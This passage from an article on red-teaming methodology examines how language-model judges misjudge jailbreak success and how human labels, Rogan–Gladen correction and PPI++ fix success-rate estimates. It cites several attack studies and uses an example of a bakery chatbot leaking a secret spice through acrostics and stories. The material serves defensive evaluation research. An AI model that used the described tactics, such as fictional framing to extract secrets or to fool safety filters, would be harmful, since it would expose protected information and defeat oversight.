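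The variation should therefore test the measurement. If a person reads the poem and finds the name of the spice in it, the finding is valid, even if the chatbot rarely writes such a poem. Repeated runs still help estimate how often the attack works, and reworded requests help estimate how broad the weakness is. A developer needs both estimates to decide what to repair first, but a low estimate does not make the disclosure false.

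One verified harm is enough to support a finding only if the test matched the product in the ways that mattered. Before testers accept it, they should check the temperature, tools and other settings against the list of what had to stay fixed.

A flaw in a judge can also be a real weakness in a product. Llama Guard, one of the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, is a safeguard model that developers can also use to filter a chatbot's messages. Suppose a bakery's chatbot spells out a secret in an acrostic. If Llama Guard overlooks it during a test, the testers miss one successful attack. If the bakery uses Llama Guard as a filter, the same mistake lets customers get the secret. A filter can also block harmless bedtime stories if it mistakes bakers whispering in a story for a disclosure. The testers should record either flaw as a finding about the filter, with its own success criterion, and should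 not count a false alarm as misbehaviour by the chatbot.

### Re-scoring only the accepted attacks

A common shortcut is to give another judge the attacks that the first judge accepted. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) did this for an attacker that evolves prompts, and reports a 100% success rate against all 36 target models. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, scores the candidates, and its verdicts also determine the reported success rate. The search stops as soon as Qwen3-8B accepts an answer, so if it accepts one wrongly, the program records a success and never returns to that request.

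Alotaibi and Ahmed took the attacks that Qwen3-8B had scored as successful on two benchmarks and re-scored them with the judge prompts that came with those benchmarks. Every attack passed. But selecting the attacks this way concentrated Qwen3-8B's false positives in the batch, and another judge with similar faults would repeat them. The batch also contained no known failures, so the 100% pass rate could mean either that every attack was real or that the new prompts would have passed any answer.

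Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge most of this. They used the benchmarks' prompts but not the judge models the benchmarks specify. They say the most valuable extension of their study would be a check with a held-out judge and human labels.

They also compared Qwen3-8B with GPT-4 on 365 stored answers, including some that Qwen3-8B had rejected. They write that Qwen3-8B was the stricter judge, so GPT-4 would have produced even higher success rates. If the caption of their table is right, the table shows the opposite, with Qwen3-8B accepting 54 answers that GPT-4 rejected and GPT-4 accepting six that Qwen3-8B rejected. The caption might have swapped the codes for success and refusal, but it is probably right, because the researchers had aimed for a sample with about 70% successes. Qwen3-8B accepted 65% of the answers if the caption is right and only 35% if the codes are swapped. Assuming the caption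 is right, GPT-4 rejected 23% of the answers that Qwen3-8B accepted (54 of 237).

Re-scoring flagged attacks can remove many false findings if the new judges are strict. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models and had five judge models from different companies re-examine every attack that the search's own scorer had flagged. An attack counted as a success only if at least four judges confirmed it. The judges confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8, which reduced the success rate from about 49% to 7.7%. They confirmed 93.8% of the flagged attacks from a tree-search method on Fable 5.1.

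The number of judges on a panel can be misleading. Franco had previously used three judges, but one confirmed 99% to 100% of the flags and so contributed almost nothing. On the new panel, Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20% of the flags, while the others confirmed 58% to 67%. Requiring four of the five judges to confirm a flag therefore came close to requiring all four of the others to confirm it. The panel also reviewed only flagged answers, so it could not find real successes that the scorer had missed.

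### What people should read

To find both kinds of error, people have to read unflagged answers as well. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, did this well. The researchers randomly chose 100 records of agent runs across different agent systems and defences, regardless of whether the attacks had succeeded. Human reviewers saw the task, the log, the agent's final answer and the files it had made, but no earlier verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96 records and found that it had wrongly reported a success in the other four.

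The judge and the people disagreed only four times, each time in the same direction. The study's test found no evidence of a systematic difference between them (p = 0.125), but 0.125 is the lowest p-value this test can give with four disagreements, so it could not have detected a bias.

Hiding the judge's verdict from reviewers is important because people tend to lean towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study from another field, lists this as a weakness of its own labels because its labelling form showed the verdict.

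Even a well-run check can produce a misleading error rate if the researchers divide by the wrong number. For *PISmith* (2026), which trained an attacker to write prompt injections, two people checked 200 successful and unsuccessful attempts without seeing the judge's decisions. They found four failed attempts that the judge had marked as successful. The paper gives 2% as an upper bound on the false positive rate, but this divides the four errors by all 200 attempts instead of by only those that really failed. If 40 attempts had really failed, for example, the rate would be 10%.

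A random sample may contain too few successes to be useful. Timm and colleagues therefore balanced 400 of their 600 sampled answers between those their judge had flagged and those it had not. This gives reviewers more flagged answers to check, but it changes the sample's proportions, so they need to weight the results before using them to describe the whole run.

The bakery's employees found disclosures in 60% of the flagged answers and 3% of the others. The run had 3,000 flagged answers and 7,000 unflagged ones, so the estimated number of disclosures is

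3,000 × 0.60 + 7,000 × 0.03 = 2,010,

or about 20% of all attempts. The weights also change the judge's *specificity*, the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. In the employees' sample this was 97 of 137, or 71%, but for the whole run it is about 6,790 of 7,990, or 85%. The estimate is still rough. With only three disclosures in 100 unflagged answers, the total among all 7,000 could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 600.

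### Several flags on the same request

A short formula shows how much it helps to collect several flagged answers to a request, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* advises. If each flag is real with probability π, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k flags is real is

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

If a judge's precision is 22% and its flags are independent, the chance that at least one flag is correct is 22% for one flag, 71% for five and 92% for ten. The study corrects an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This is reasonable if each successful request has one flag, but if each has ten independent flags, it would reduce a success rate of 100% to 22% when the true rate is about 92%.

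On some requests, nearly all of a judge's flags are false. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) collected 30,000 answers to each of 400 requests from a small Qwen model. A judge called Granite flagged 4.4% of the 12 million answers as unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. On the 20 requests that were hardest to jailbreak, Granite flagged about 1.4% of the answers, or roughly 420 per request, and nearly all of those flags were false.

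Even hundreds of flags do not prove that a request has worked. They are useful because people can read several of the flagged answers, and one real disclosure among them is enough to prove it.

### Correcting a success rate

The steps so far concern individual findings. Testers also want to know how often the attacks really succeeded, and epidemiologists have long had a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. With an imperfect judge, the observed success rate is

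true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The bakery's judge has a sensitivity of about 0.90 and a specificity of about 0.85, and it flagged 30% of the answers. The corrected rate is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%, which matches the estimate from the weighted sample. The correction applies only to the total, so it can't be used to tell which flags are false.

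*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. Suppose the bakery had estimated the judge's error rates from 100 labelled disclosures and 100 labelled harmless answers. The true success rate would then be between about 12% and 28% by the paper's variance formula, however many answers the judge scored. Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity, because most of the attempts failed. The paper's method for allocating labels would therefore have people label nearly three harmless answers for every disclosure.

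The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same in the run as on the labelled answers. Lee and colleagues show that the proportion of successes can differ between the two sets without invalidating the correction. They consider equal error rates plausible because researchers normally use the same judge and prompt for both sets. But a search can raise the error rates without any change to the judge, because it selects unusual answers and may select them because the judge gets them wrong.

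Suppose the bakery had measured the specificity of 0.85 on ordinary customer conversations, and the attacker's stories had lowered it to 0.70. The testers would still calculate a success rate of 20%. With the right specificity, the result is

(0.30 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.

All 3,000 flags would be false, and the correction would have turned them into an apparently careful estimate of 2,000 disclosures.

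The denominator of the formula, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers, so the correction can give impossible results, especially when there are few labels. In one part of the study of recommenders, where the specificity was estimated from only three labels, three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

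Measuring a judge's error rates on one target and applying them to another is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares the answers of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A red-teamer who borrowed error rates in this way could report the safer of two models as the more dangerous one.

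### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

The safest source of labels is a random sample of the run itself. Testers can then use *prediction-powered inference*, which starts from the success rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts on the rest of the run. In a version called PPI++, the estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the whole run − judge's rate in the sample).

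Suppose people label 200 random answers from the bakery's run and find disclosures in 21% of them, while the judge flags 31% of the same answers. It flagged 30% of the whole run, so the sample probably contains slightly more disclosures than the run does, and the formula lowers the human rate a little. The number λ determines how much the judge's verdicts count. The value that makes the estimate most precise is about

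true rate × (1 − true rate) × J / [observed rate × (1 − observed rate)],

which is 0.57 for the bakery. The estimate is then 0.21 + 0.57 × (0.30 − 0.31), or 20.4%. In this example, the judge's verdicts improve the precision about as much as 150 more human labels would. If the judge were useless, J and λ would be zero, and the estimate would simply be the human rate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared several estimators and found that PPI++ makes better use of labels than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Fiedler also found PPI++ the steadiest option, but in the biology comparison it overstated Gemma's lead as 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

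Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction to PPI++ because it lets testers reuse old labels after the success rate has changed, while reusing them would bias PPI++. This advantage largely disappears in red-teaming because a search can also change the judge's error rates. Testers therefore need new labels from each run.

The correction is sometimes less precise than having people label the same number of random answers and ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods and found that, when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction is more precise only if both exceed about 85%. Even at 95%, it is more precise only if the true success rate is between about 6% and 94%. A well-defended target will often fail less than 6% of the time. For such a target, testers can instead have people read a larger share of the flagged answers than of the others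 and weight the results, as in the bakery's check.

### Error bounds that assume independent mistakes

Some researchers try to show by calculation that judge errors could not have changed their results much. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) does this for an attacker that holds conversations of up to eight turns. After each turn, a judge rates the target's behavior as no violation, a violation or a severe violation. The attacker uses these ratings to plan its next message, and one severe violation counts as a successful attack.

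The researchers had two people label 279 conversations from attack runs, which is much better than relying on ordinary outputs. The judge wrongly reported a violation in 15 of 157 harmless conversations and missed 18 of 122 real violations. To allow for sampling error, the researchers rounded these rates up to 12% and 15%. They then used the Rogan–Gladen correction on their average success rate of 70.6% and reported a true rate of about 70%, with a range of 68% to 73%. But their formula actually gives

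(0.706 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.15) = 0.80.

The corrected result is therefore ten points higher than the published one and well outside the published range. But the corrected result is also unreliable, because the error rates cover violations of any severity and only severe violations count as successes.

Rahman and colleagues also estimate that about 95% of the reported successes are real. They add a 5% chance of a false severe verdict to a very small chance that the judge makes a milder mistake on several turns in a row. That second chance is so small because they treat the mistakes as independent. But a judge that misreads the attacker's fictional framing on the first turn may well misread it on every later turn.

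Independent errors would also make a false success more likely over a whole conversation. If the 5% chance of a false severe verdict applies to each turn, a harmless eight-turn conversation has a 34% chance of at least one, and one is enough to count as a success. The share of successes that are false also depends on how often attacks really succeed, so it is not the same as the chance that a failed attack looks successful.

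Rahman and colleagues describe their figures as first-order estimates. They acknowledge that errors may be correlated and may vary between targets and kinds of harm. They also point out that a wrong verdict during the search changes what the attacker does next, and correcting the final count can't undo that. To measure this effect, they suggest repeating the search with a different judge or having people review complete conversations.
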